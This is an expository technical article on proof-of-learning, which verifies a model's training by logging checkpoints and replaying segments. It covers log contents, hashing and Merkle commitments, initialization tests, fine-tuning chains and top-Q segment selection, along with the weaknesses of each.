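# Proof-of-learning: verifying a training run by replaying its checkpoints

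## What proof-of-learning is and what it builds on

Proof-of-learning (PoL) is a protocol for checking how a developer trained a machine-learning model. During training, the developer keeps a log of model copies saved at intervals and the data used between them. Another party can later re-run parts of the training from this log and compare the results with the saved copies. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and designs as recent as November 2026 build on it.

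A finished model is a file of numbers, its weights. Anyone who copies the file has the same model as the developer, and the weights do not show who computed them, from what data, or with how much computation. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) note in *Training Witnesses* that a language model temporarily overfits to samples it has just seen and picks up the rough order of its training data, so an examiner can partly test a claimed order. But these traces would also be present if the developer had added undeclared data, and they do not identify the developer.

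Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. The first is settling ownership disputes. A companion article, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), compares a model to a car, which belongs to whoever paid for it, with computation taking the place of money. If two parties claim the same model, an arbitrator needs evidence of which one did the computation. The second use is outsourced training, where a developer spreads the work over other people's machines and a worker may return wrong weights, through a hardware fault or on purpose. In both cases, the party that trained the model and submits the log is the prover, and the party that checks the log is the verifier. The verifier might be a court's expert in an ownership dispute, and is the developer in outsourced training.

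### Training, as far as a replay needs it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, the weights W, arranged in layers according to a fixed plan, the architecture. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch, a small random subset of the training examples, and computes the loss L, a number that measures how far the model's predictions on that batch are from the right answers. Then it computes the gradient ∇L, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves all the weights the other way:

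W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇L

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the step changes the weight to 0.48. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the batches are chosen at random. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. For their tests, Jia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 50,000 small images each. They used batches of 128, which gives 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 steps over 200 epochs.

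Many training programs also use earlier gradients in each update, for instance by keeping a running average of them. The values kept for this purpose are called the optimizer state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and any optimizer state, which together allow an interrupted run to resume. Developers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes and to pick the most accurate version of the model at the end. The number of steps between two consecutive checkpoints is the checkpoint interval, k, and those k steps form a segment.

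The whole protocol depends on replay, in which a verifier loads a checkpoint from the middle of a run, trains on the same batches with the same settings, and arrives at the next checkpoint, up to small numerical differences. The verifier can replay a segment without redoing anything before it because each step depends only on the current state, the batch and the settings, not on how the run reached that state. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov process.

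### Fixing a log so that nobody can change it later

The cryptography in PoL is mostly standard. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A published hash therefore works as a commitment, making later changes to the data detectable without revealing the data, provided outsiders cannot guess them. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a commitment as a short fingerprint that locks a large piece of data and that the owner can later open at chosen positions.

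A Merkle tree commits to many items at once. It hashes each item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. Someone who knows only the root can confirm that a given item belongs to a set of 1,024 using the item and ten other hashes.

A digital signature ties a message to a person or organisation. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. A timestamp from a trusted service or a public ledger shows that a piece of data existed at a certain time. Signature schemes depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and assumptions about which problems are hard can be wrong. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature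 scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but it matters somewhat for a log that may be needed as evidence in a dispute years after its owner signed it.

A replay typically produces weights close to the logged ones but not identical to them. Hashes can't measure this closeness, because two sets of weights that differ only in the last decimal place have unrelated hashes. Jia and colleagues therefore left Merkle trees out of the 2021 design and had the verifier compare the weights as numbers. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a descendant of PoL for scientific collaborations, uses both methods. The scientist who trains the model publishes one Merkle root per epoch, which fixes that epoch's checkpoints, and the verifier then replays segments and measures the numerical distance between the replayed and logged weights.

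### The 2021 protocol

The prover trains as usual and saves the weights every k steps, along with a record of the batches and settings. It encrypts this log with the verifier's public key so that nobody else can copy it, signs the result, and publishes it or its signature with a timestamp. When someone questions the training, the verifier checks the signature and decrypts the log. It then tests whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw or, if the prover started from an existing model, whether that model has its own valid log. Next it chooses some segments and replays each one from its first checkpoint. The reproduction error is the distance between the weights the replay reaches and the weights in the log, and the verifier rejects the log if any segment's error exceeds a tolerance, δ. The protocol assumes an honest verifier that both sides trust.

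### Six aims, unevenly met

Jia and colleagues list six properties that a proof-of-learning should have. They support some with measurements but only hope that others hold, and their theorems cover less than a reader might expect.

- Correctness: an honest log should pass with high probability. Jia and colleagues describe this as analytically proved, but their theorem is narrower. It states that if every step adds a little independent random noise, the uncertainty about where a run ends up (its entropy) grows linearly with the number of steps. That is a good reason to compare short segments instead of whole runs. Whether honest logs actually pass is a matter of measurement, on two image classifiers, and partly of definition, since the verifier is supposed to set the tolerance above the error of honest replays.

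- Security: a forged log should fail with high probability. Here the paper offers an argument that the forging strategies its authors considered cost at least as much as training, which is short of a proof about all strategies, and Nguyen and colleagues report that later work contradicts it.

- Cheap verification: checking should ideally cost less than training, and should succeed on different hardware from the prover's. The saving needs no experiment, because it is simply the share of the steps that the verifier leaves out. Agreement between machines does need one.

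- Any model: the method should work for models of every kind and size. The authors infer this from the form of the update, since other gradient-based methods also proceed one step at a time from the current state. They tested two residual networks, a common design for image classification, with 20 and 50 layers. The inference is plausible, but it was an inference.

- Low overhead: keeping the log should add little to the cost of training. This rests mainly on the fact that developers save checkpoints already. On the two classifiers, one checkpoint per epoch, which is ordinary practice, kept replays well short of the distance between two unrelated models.

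- Short proof: the log should be small relative to the number of steps, ideally the same size however long the run. The protocol misses this aim. With E epochs of S steps the log holds about E·S/k checkpoints, each as large as the model, so at a fixed interval its size grows in direct proportion to the length of training. One checkpoint per epoch in a 200-epoch run means 200 full copies of the model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the storage requirements are considerable.

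### Why re-execution and not a cryptographic proof

Computer scientists have long studied how to check someone else's computation, and the simplest method is to repeat it. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof, in which the prover rewrites the computation as a large system of equations and produces a short certificate that the equations hold. Anyone can check the certificate without repeating the computation. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the guarantees of such a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that a cheating prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights and other private inputs secret.

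That guarantees much more than a few successful replays do. Jia and colleagues decided against it because of the burden on the trainer. The cryptographic methods they knew of were for running a finished model, not training one, and required changing the algorithm to suit the cryptography. PoL leaves the architecture and training algorithm unchanged, and the trainer only adds logging.

Judged by computing time, the choice still looks reasonable five years later. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step on language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This is the favourable case, because the fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. For full training, Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a proof system that needs about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an older image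 classifier. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps, as long as the ones in the 2021 paper, would take more than two years to prove if the steps were proved one after another. Liang and colleagues call a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their own system instead proves only how well the finished model scores on data that an auditor picks, so it does not verify the training itself.

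Much of the slowness comes from a mismatch with AI hardware. GPUs work best with low-precision floating-point numbers, while these proofs use exact arithmetic on integers modulo a prime. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues put the total memory at about 2.9 terabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The provers they measured also convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers first, so the computation they prove is not quite the one a developer would ordinarily run. Training adds further difficulties because, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, it is long, often randomised, and carries its state from each step to the next.

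PoL does not provide formal assurance. Xia and colleagues class checkpoint replay among the methods that need little computation but offer "statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees". No theorem in the 2021 paper bounds the chance that a false log of any kind passes verification, so the value of a pass depends on which segments the verifier replayed and how tight the tolerance was. PoL also reduces privacy, because the verifier needs to see the weights and data for every segment it replays. The verifier also needs hardware that can train the model, whereas a laptop can check a cryptographic proof.

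### The comparison with proof-of-work

The name proof-of-learning echoes proof-of-work, an older idea from cryptography. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in the early 1990s as a defence against junk mail. A sender would have to solve a small computational puzzle for each message, which would take an ordinary user little computing time but a mass mailer a lot. Bitcoin uses the same idea to decide who may add the next block of transactions to its ledger. Miners try one number after another until the hash of the block starts with enough zeros. Nobody can predict a hash without computing it, so there is no better method than trial and error.

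Checking a solution takes one attempt. By the figures in BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the difficulty set on 27 November 2026 corresponds to 1,038.6 billion billion hashes per second at one block every ten minutes. A block therefore takes about 6.2 × 10^23 attempts on average, and the checker repeats only the successful one. (A lucky miner may need far fewer, so the evidence is about average work.)

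PoL takes from this the idea that some information is hard to obtain without doing the work. In Bitcoin that information is the winning number, and in PoL it is the sequence of intermediate weights. But training already takes a lot of computation, and Jia and colleagues did not want to add more. Their protocol also lacks Bitcoin's enormous gap between the computation needed to do the work and the computation needed to check it. A winning hash can be recognized by its leading zeros, which a wrong guess almost never produces, but a correct gradient has no such mark. The verifier has to recompute the gradient using the same batch and model, which takes as much arithmetic as the original step, so replaying the whole run takes as much as training did. The 2021 paper therefore formally requires only that the expected computation for verification not exceed that for training.

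A verifier can therefore save compute only by replaying less of the training run. Replaying a tenth of the segments takes roughly a tenth of the compute used for training, but it gives no direct evidence about the other nine tenths. The choice of segments therefore matters a great deal in PoL, and it has no counterpart in Bitcoin.

A cryptographic proof can make training take less computation to check than to perform, but producing the proof adds work for the prover. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the prover spends 16.8 seconds producing a proof of one fine-tuning step, which a laptop then checks in 7.6 milliseconds. *PoGO* (2025), a design for a blockchain whose miners train models instead of solving puzzles, aims to make verification easier than training with less extra work. Miners commit to new weights and have to show that the update lowered the model's loss, and verifiers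 make random checks on a coarsely rounded version of the gradient. Verification takes significantly less computation than training, partly because a lower loss is easier to confirm than the claim that particular batches, in a particular order, produced these weights.

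## Recording the training log

The prover has to write the log during training because most of its contents exist only then. Each step overwrites the previous weights, and a new random draw will not pick the same batches. Jia and colleagues give the recording procedure in nineteen lines of pseudocode. It is that short partly because it leaves unstated several conditions that a replay requires, which later designs have had to specify.

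### The creation algorithm

The procedure takes the dataset D, the training settings, the number of epochs E, the steps per epoch S, the checkpoint interval k and the verifier's public key. It begins with four empty lists. Unless the prover starts from an existing model, the procedure draws starting weights W_0 at random and records the sampling rule in the settings.

Once training begins, the program randomly divides the training examples into S batches at the start of each epoch. It numbers the steps from the start of the run, so step s of epoch e has the number t = e·S + s, with both counts starting at zero. At each step it updates the weights from W_t to W_(t+1) and adds three entries to the log: the positions of the batch's examples in the dataset, a hash of the examples themselves, and the settings used. When t is a multiple of k, it also saves W_t, the weights from before the step.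 At other steps it adds a blank to the list of weights so that all four lists stay aligned. After the last step, the program encrypts the lists with the verifier's public key and signs the result with the prover's private key.

The log therefore has four parts, which Jia and colleagues write as (W, I, H, A):

- W holds the weights, saved every k steps.
- I holds the batch indices, which tell the verifier which examples to use at each step.
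- H holds a hash of each batch. An index says only where an example sits in the dataset, so it points to a different image if someone re-sorts or edits the files. The hash exposes the change.
- A holds auxiliary information such as the learning rate, the optimizer, the loss function and the architecture. Any algorithm named here must come from a known list of accepted ones or have its own PoL.

For a toy example, take a dataset of six examples, numbered 0 to 5, and batches of two. An epoch then has three steps. The prover trains for two epochs with k = 3 and lowers the learning rate η after the first. (The hashes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

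| Step t | Weights (W) | Batch indices (I) | Batch hash (H) | Settings (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W_0 | 4, 1 | 9c1e | plain gradient descent, η = 0.1 |
| 1 | blank | 0, 5 | 27fa | same |
| 2 | blank | 3, 2 | e08b | same |
| 3 | W_3 | 2, 0 | 51d3 | plain gradient descent, η = 0.01 |
| 4 | blank | 5, 4 | b64c | same |
| 5 | blank | 1, 3 | 0a97 | same |

To replay the first segment, the verifier loads W_0, trains on the first three batches with η = 0.1, and compares the result with W_3. The second segment should end at W_6, but the log doesn't contain it. The loop stops at step 5 and saves weights only before a step, so the algorithm as printed never records the finished model. This does little harm if the verifier already has that model and knows to use it as W_6. The code that Jia and colleagues released saves one more checkpoint after the last step, which is safer.

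### What a replay needs besides weights and batches

Weights alone are enough to resume plain gradient descent, but few developers use it. The released training script uses momentum, in which each step follows a running sum v of past gradients. At each step, v becomes 0.9v plus the new gradient, and the weight moves by η times v. Take a weight whose gradient stays at 2, with η = 0.01. After three steps v is 5.42, and the fourth step brings it to 6.88 and moves the weight by 0.069. A verifier who starts from the weights alone has v = 0, so the same step moves the weight by only 0.02, and the replay diverges at its first step even though the prover was honest. The script avoids this by saving the optimizer state in every checkpoint, along with the position in the learning-rate schedule. The verifier has to supply other settings, including the architecture, and is instructed to enter the same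 values that the prover used.

Training many networks also involves random choices within a step. Dropout switches off a random part of the network for one batch, and augmentation randomly alters the training images, for instance by flipping or cropping them. The 2021 paper's analysis assumes "deterministic dropout masks", meaning that a replay switches off the same parts, but the paper's algorithm has no explicit log entry to ensure this. Programs draw these choices from a random-number generator, which computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. The seed is enough to repeat a run from the beginning, but to start a replay at step 40,000, a verifier also needs the generator's state at that step or must work through every draw since step 0.

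When a model is trained on several GPUs, each process has its own random number generator. In *Match One, Learn with Graph* (2026), a paper on object detection, the researchers choose a base seed s, and process number r uses s + r. Someone who repeats the run on four GPUs instead of eight applies different random draws to the data, even with the same base seed. The researchers therefore keep the number of GPUs fixed, along with the software and the seed.

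Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that the same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step exactly. To do this, they used a generator that computes the value at position i directly from the seed and i, so it has no running state to save.

A list of indices is a good record of the data order for 50,000 images, but language models train on text from many sources. The program joins this text end to end and cuts it into pieces of equal length, 4,097 tokens (words or parts of words) in OPEN-1B. A checkpoint can fall in the middle of a document, so the saved state of OPEN-1B's data stream includes how many documents the run has taken from each source, how many times it has gone through each source, the state of the generator that picks the next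 source, and the text left over from the last cut. Donaghy and colleagues also number the pieces before dividing them among the GPUs, because the order in an ordinary data loader depends on the number of GPUs, and an auditor may have one where the developers had 48.

The log should also name the software and hardware. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what is needed to reproduce a finished model's output exactly, including the versions of the framework, GPU driver and numerical libraries, the type and number of GPUs, how the work is divided between them, and the number format of the weights. All of these matter for training too. The paper describes such items as necessary but not sufficient for an exact match, because some operations give varying results even on the same machine. Recording them is mainly useful for diagnosis, because a verifier whose replay fails can see how the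 two set-ups differed.

A prover can test whether a checkpoint is complete by resuming from it and comparing the result with a run that never stopped. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), a study of networks that learn to generalize late, did this and found relative deviations below one in a million. However, it compared only logged summaries such as the loss, the accuracy and the overall size of the weights. Two sets of weights can have the same size without being close, so for PoL the prover should compare the weights themselves.

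### How SciCheck and OVIG make the record explicit

SciCheck, from November 2026, defines the log to include most of this state. For each segment, the scientist who trains the model records the starting weights, optimizer state and augmentation state, the batch indices, and the final weights. Nguyen and colleagues put the settings in a separate "blueprint", which the scientist posts before training. It fixes the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure for one attempt. After a rejection, the scientist can post a new blueprint, but the old one stays on the ledger with its verdict.

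*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the prover to record even less. The system is for a customer who pays a provider to train an existing model further. The customer publishes the whole job in advance: the initial model, the data, the optimizer and loss, the random seeds, the data order, the learning-rate schedule and the numerical precision. Anyone can work out from this which batch belongs to each step, so the provider doesn't choose the batches or need to record them. It saves only the weights it is training and any optimizer state, at the start of the run and at the end of each segment.

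This gives a compact log and leaves little room for argument about what the provider should have done. But it requires somebody to specify the whole job beforehand, and long runs do not always go to plan. An early attempt at OPEN-1B became unstable within about 2,500 steps, and its developers had to change how they rounded the weights. In SciCheck or OVIG, such a change would require a new blueprint or a new job. The 2021 log records the settings at each step, so it can accommodate changes the developer makes during the run.

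SciCheck and OVIG also differ in how they connect the segments. In SciCheck, the weights at each boundary are recorded twice, as the end of one segment and the start of the next. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check that the two copies match, or that the last segment ends at the submitted model. Successful replays therefore do not show that the segments led to that model. Comparing the committed hashes would fix this with little computation. In OVIG, the provider commits to a single ordered sequence of states, so the state that ends one segment also begins the next. The verifiers also check that the first state matches the published initial model, that the last matches the delivered model, and that the provider did not change any weights outside the job.

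### Encryption, signature and timestamp

The prover could edit a complete log, and other people could copy it. The prover encrypts the log and then signs it, so anyone can check the signature but only the verifier can read the contents. Someone else could still copy the encrypted file, sign it and claim to have come first. A timestamp deals with this, since the true author will have published earlier. However, it shows only that the log existed by that date, not when, or even whether, the training took place.

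To encrypt the log for the verifier, the prover must know who the verifier will be. This is known in outsourced training, but in an ownership dispute a court may not appoint its expert until years after training. Encrypting the log again with that expert's key produces a different file, which the old signature and timestamp do not cover. The prover can avoid this problem by signing and timestamping a hash of the unencrypted log, and encrypting the log only once the verifier is known.

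The released training script doesn't encrypt or sign anything. Encryption and signing are standard techniques, so this is a small gap, but anyone who builds on the script has to add them.

### Private training data

If the dataset is public, the verifier can assemble the batches from their indices. For private data, Jia and colleagues describe "lazy verification", in which the prover publishes the batch hashes but withholds the data. After the verifier chooses segments to replay, the prover hands over their batches, and the verifier hashes them and checks the results against the published hashes. The prover has to publish the hashes beforehand because otherwise it could pick data afterwards to suit the log. It also has to keep an exact copy of the dataset for as long as it may need the proof.

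The released script computes one hash for the entire dataset, so a verifier needs the entire dataset to check it, which defeats the purpose of releasing single batches. The script also hashes the printed text of each image. The NumPy library abbreviates this text for arrays of more than 1,000 numbers, and a CIFAR image has 3,072, so the hash omits most of the image. It also omits the labels. It is better to hash the raw bytes of images and labels, batch by batch. If outsiders might guess what is in a batch, the prover can add a secret random value before hashing to keep them from confirming the guess.

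Showing data on request protects less of it than one might expect. If the verifier replays Q segments of k steps in each of E epochs, the expected share of the dataset that it sees is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

Replaying one step per epoch exposes about 40% of the data to the verifier in a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, as in the 2021 experiments. Replaying a tenth of each epoch exposes practically all of it, because training reshuffles the same examples every epoch. A run that goes through its data only once exposes much less, because the verifier sees only the share it replays.

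The weights have less protection than the data. In the 2021 protocol the verifier decrypts the whole log, so it sees every checkpoint, all the batch indices and all the settings, even if it replays only a few segments. A careless verifier could leak the model and its full training history, so the protocol relies heavily on the assumption that both sides trust the verifier. Jia and colleagues suggest that multi-party computation, in which parties compute on data without showing it to each other, could keep the training data confidential, with added overhead. SciCheck exposes less because the verifier receives only the segments it has drawn. In OVIG the initial model and data are public from the start, and Su and colleagues state that they offer no data privacy during an audit.

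### Committing to the checkpoints

Because the log takes up so much storage, Jia and colleagues considered storing hashes instead of weights. The prover would hash each set of weights together with the previous hash, forming a chain. They rejected this scheme because even an honest replay gives a different hash. Locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar inputs the same hash, might solve this problem. But the designer would have to decide how similar the weights must be for every run length, checkpoint interval and number of replays, and Jia and colleagues left that to future work.

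Their objection applies to using hashes in place of checkpoints. If the prover keeps the checkpoints and uses hashes only to commit to them, numerical drift doesn't affect the hash check, because the verifier never hashes its own result. The verifier hashes the two checkpoints that the prover sends for a segment, confirms that they match the commitment, and then replays the segment as usual.

With a Merkle tree over the checkpoints, the prover has to publish only the root. A run with 201 checkpoints needs a tree with eight levels of hashing, so to open one checkpoint the prover sends the file and eight hashes, which total 256 bytes with SHA-256. The other 200 files can stay private. The root doesn't depend on anyone's key, so the verifier can be appointed later. In OVIG, each item in the tree contains the segment number and step number as well as the weights and optimizer state. The numbers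 prevent the prover from passing off a checkpoint as one from another point in the run. The hashes depend on the exact bytes, so the prover and verifier need to agree on one file layout.

Hashes can replace stored weights if replays are exact. Donaghy and colleagues make every machine do its arithmetic in the same order, so a correct replay of OPEN-1B reproduces the training state bit for bit and an auditor can compare hashes. They publish a hash for every step but a checkpoint for only every hundredth. Gensyn, the company that trained OPEN-1B, has also developed Verde, a protocol that finds the first step, and the single operation within it, where two parties' results differ. A referee then has to recompute only that operation. Making replays exact slowed OPEN-1B's training to about a fifth of the speed of ordinary optimized code.

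SciCheck uses one root per epoch, instead of one for the whole run, which reduces how much the scientist has to store at any time. The scientist posts each epoch's root to a public ledger, and a random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which of that epoch's segments the verifier will replay. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments drawn so far.

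If the total number of draws is fixed and the scientist learns of them epoch by epoch, the scientist can tell when the last one has come up, and after that the check no longer deters cheating. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding on each segment independently with the same probability, so the scientist can't predict later draws from past ones. They have not implemented this or the ledger commitments, and in their experiments the program drew all the segments at the start of a run. Deletion is also permanent, so a court that takes up a case three years later could replay only the segments that survive. Committing epoch by epoch therefore seems better suited to checks during or soon after training than to ownership disputes.

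### Recording faults and how they appear

An honest prover can fail verification if its log is incomplete. Before signing the log, the prover can check for this by replaying a few segments from different parts of the run. The pattern of failures often points to the cause.

| Recording fault | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| No checkpoint after the last step | The last segment has nothing to compare with, and the log stops short of the finished model. |
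| No optimizer state | The first segment passes, because the optimizer has no history yet. Later segments go wrong at their first step. |
| No learning-rate schedule | Segments pass until the rate first changes, then fail. |
| No seed for dropout or augmentation | All segments may fail, and two replays by the same verifier disagree with each other. |
| A seed, but no generator state at the checkpoints | Only the first segment passes. |
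| No record of the number of GPUs | Replays may fail despite the right seed, because the random draws or the data order differ. |
| Indices that differ from the order the data loader used | The batch hashes match the data, but the replays fail. |
| Changes to the dataset since training | The batch hashes fail before any replay begins. |
| No software or hardware versions | Errors may be high throughout, and the verifier cannot tell whether different equipment explains them. |
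| Checkpoints re-saved in another file format | The files do not match the Merkle root, although the weights are the same. |
| No link between neighbouring segments | Every replay passes, but nothing ties the segments to each other or to the finished model. |

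## Checking the starting weights and choosing segments to replay

A replay shows that the weights at the end of a segment follow from the weights at its start, but not where the first weights of the run came from. Suppose someone copies a finished model, trains it for a few more steps and logs those steps correctly. Every replay will pass, because they did the computation in the log. They could claim that the starting weights were an extraordinarily fortunate random draw. Jia and colleagues call this a "lucky" initialization, and the verifier has to rule it out before passing replays are good evidence that this person trained the model.

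The same gap matters when measuring how much computation went into a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, describes how a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended. Each short run might then stay below a limit that the long run exceeds.

### Do the weights look freshly drawn?

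Developers usually draw starting weights from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. The prover names its method in the log. It has to choose the method from a public list, since otherwise it could invent a distribution to fit any weights it liked. The verifier therefore knows which distribution each layer's weights should follow at step 0.

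Jia and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare each layer's starting weights with the distribution they were supposedly drawn from. For every value x, the verifier computes the share of the layer's weights that lie below x and the share that the claimed distribution predicts. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between these shares. The verifier uses D and the number of weights in the layer, m, to compute a p-value, the probability that a random draw from the claimed distribution would show a gap at least this large. If any layer's p-value is below a chosen significance level, 0.01 in the 2021 experiments, the verifier rejects the log.

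For a large layer of m weights, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a D of about 1.63/√m. If the claimed distribution is symmetric around zero but 52% of a layer's weights are negative, D is at least 0.02. A layer of 2,304 weights may well pass, since its limit is 0.034, but a layer of 36,864 weights fails because its limit is 0.0085.

Training quickly disturbs these distributions. Jia and colleagues applied the test to the early steps of their two image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, at least one layer of the 20-layer network failed after 7 steps on average. On CIFAR-100, the 50-layer network failed after a single step, possibly because its larger layers made the change easier to detect. At those points, the two models classified 10.5% and 1.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% and 1% for guessing. An ordinary finished model, trained for tens of thousands of steps, would almost certainly fail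 the test.

However, the test checks only how often each value occurs in a layer, not which weight has which value. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) consider such statistical checks so loose that a dishonest prover could still exploit its choice of starting weights.

### Testing many layers at once

The test can also reject honest provers. At the 0.01 level, a genuinely random layer fails 1% of the time. If a network has 20 layers and one failure is enough for rejection, the chance of rejecting an honest start is

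1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

With 50 layers it is almost 40%. This is hard to square with the aim that honest logs should pass with high probability.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 layers, the verifier would reject only if some p-value is below 0.0005, which brings the overall chance of a wrong rejection back to 1%. The test loses little sensitivity, because the limit on D rises only from 1.63/√m to about 2.04/√m. Jia and colleagues recommend the correction only if the layers were not initialized independently, which is a mistake because the 18% figure is for independent layers.

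An honest prover can also protect itself by running the test before training begins. If a layer fails by chance, the prover can draw new weights, which takes almost no computation at step 0 but would later mean repeating the whole training run.

### Regenerating the starting weights from a seed

If the prover draws its starting weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, the verifier can run the generator with the same seed and compare the weights directly, without a statistical test. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes requiring this of every run, which would also prevent the trick with the short runs.

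Choi and colleagues go further and derive the seed from the training data. The prover hashes every example, joins the hashes, appends a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed, so the prover can't adjust the data afterwards and keep the same run. The 32-bit number lets the prover try about 4.3 billion random starts on the same data, far fewer than if it could choose millions of weights freely.

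In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a design for blockchains, the seed comes from the previous block of the ledger. Nobody knows the seed in advance, so a prover who submits a model or training run prepared beforehand fails verification. The seed can also encode the prover's identity, which helps show later whose run it was.

For new runs, a seeded start seems clearly better than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. But the prover must adopt it before training, so it can't help with existing models. The prover and verifier also need a random number generator that gives the same numbers on both their machines, which ordinary generators often don't. The method of Choi and colleagues also requires the dataset to exist before training. If data arrive in instalments, the prover can compute a new seed for each, but the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces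 its training data as it trains.

### Models that start from other models

Many developers fine-tune an existing model (train it further on their own data) instead of starting from random weights. The starting weights of such a run fail the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test even if the prover is honest.

For these cases, Jia and colleagues require a chain of earlier proofs. The log must come with a previously published log for the starting model. If that model was also trained from someone else's model, its log must come with another, and so on back to a run that started from randomly drawn weights. A verifier that has already checked an earlier log only needs to look up the result.

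The chain passes only if every log in it passes, so the acceptance rates multiply. Take a model fine-tuned from a model that was itself fine-tuned from a base model. If each of the three honest logs has a 0.95 chance of passing, the chain has a chance of

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

With ten links this falls to 0.60, and to keep a ten-link chain at 0.95, each log would need a chance of about 0.995. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits very long chains, though they had none to test. Verifiers can reduce the problem by sharing their results, because a popular base model then has to pass only once and every model built on it can refer to that verdict. However, any mistake in the verdict also carries over to all of those models.

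Base models without a training log pose a harder problem. Jia and colleagues reason that a prover who can't supply an earlier log must have started from random weights, and so should take the initialization test. An honest developer who fine-tuned a downloaded model without a log would fail that test. Since developers rarely publish complete training logs, the 2021 rule would exclude most fine-tuned models today.

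Later designs fix the base model with a hash instead of checking how it was made. Su and colleagues have the customer name the initial model in the public job description, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* publishes a hash of the starting weights for every run. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, includes the base model in a job specification and puts a fingerprint of that specification in the record of every step. In a test without the fingerprint, a provider could swap in a different base model undetected.

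A hash shows that the prover started from a particular file, but not who trained the model in it. That is enough for a customer who chose the base model and only wants to know whether the provider did the fine-tuning. It isn't enough in an ownership dispute, because a rival could name the disputed model itself as the base, which amounts to claiming a lucky initialization. The verifier should therefore accept only a base model that an identifiable developer published earlier, and the prover can then claim only the training it added. OPEN-1B could support a full chain, since Donaghy and colleagues released its data and checkpoints along with a tool for replaying any step.

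### Top-Q selection

After checking the starting weights, the verifier chooses which segments to replay. The 2021 protocol uses top-Q selection. The verifier calculates how far the weights moved in each segment by subtracting each checkpoint from the next, which requires no training. It then replays the Q segments in each epoch where the weights moved farthest.

Jia and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. Valid updates tend to be small, because large steps overshoot and make training unstable, so a large movement is suspicious. They also expect errors in an invented segment to be easier to detect where the weights move a lot.

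They tested the rule on a log that joined two unrelated training runs. The log had a checkpoint at every step, so each segment was a single update. Every segment was genuine except the one at the join, where the weights jumped from one run to the other. The jump was far larger than any valid update and about as large as the reference distance, d_ref, which is the average distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture and data. Replaying only the largest update of each epoch would therefore expose the join. This would take 200 steps for a run of 200 epochs. If the verifier instead picked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random, it would have a 1 in 390 chance (about 0.3%) of finding the join.

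Choi and colleagues found the same kind of jump in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model, even though they saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. They also found a sign of the join that can be seen without replaying any training. Just after the join, the model showed no memorization of the data that the log listed before that point.

So top-Q selection is very good at finding a single large break. It has several weaknesses, though, and some of them are serious.

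The rule isn't random, so a prover can predict which segments the verifier will replay. Jia and colleagues warn that a dishonest prover could evade the check if Q is small or known. They suggest using a large Q, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy periodically.

The rule is also poorly suited to catching a prover that skipped work. Weights don't change during a skipped segment, so that segment ranks last. Choosing segments separately in every epoch helps if the prover skipped an entire epoch, but not if it skipped part of each one.

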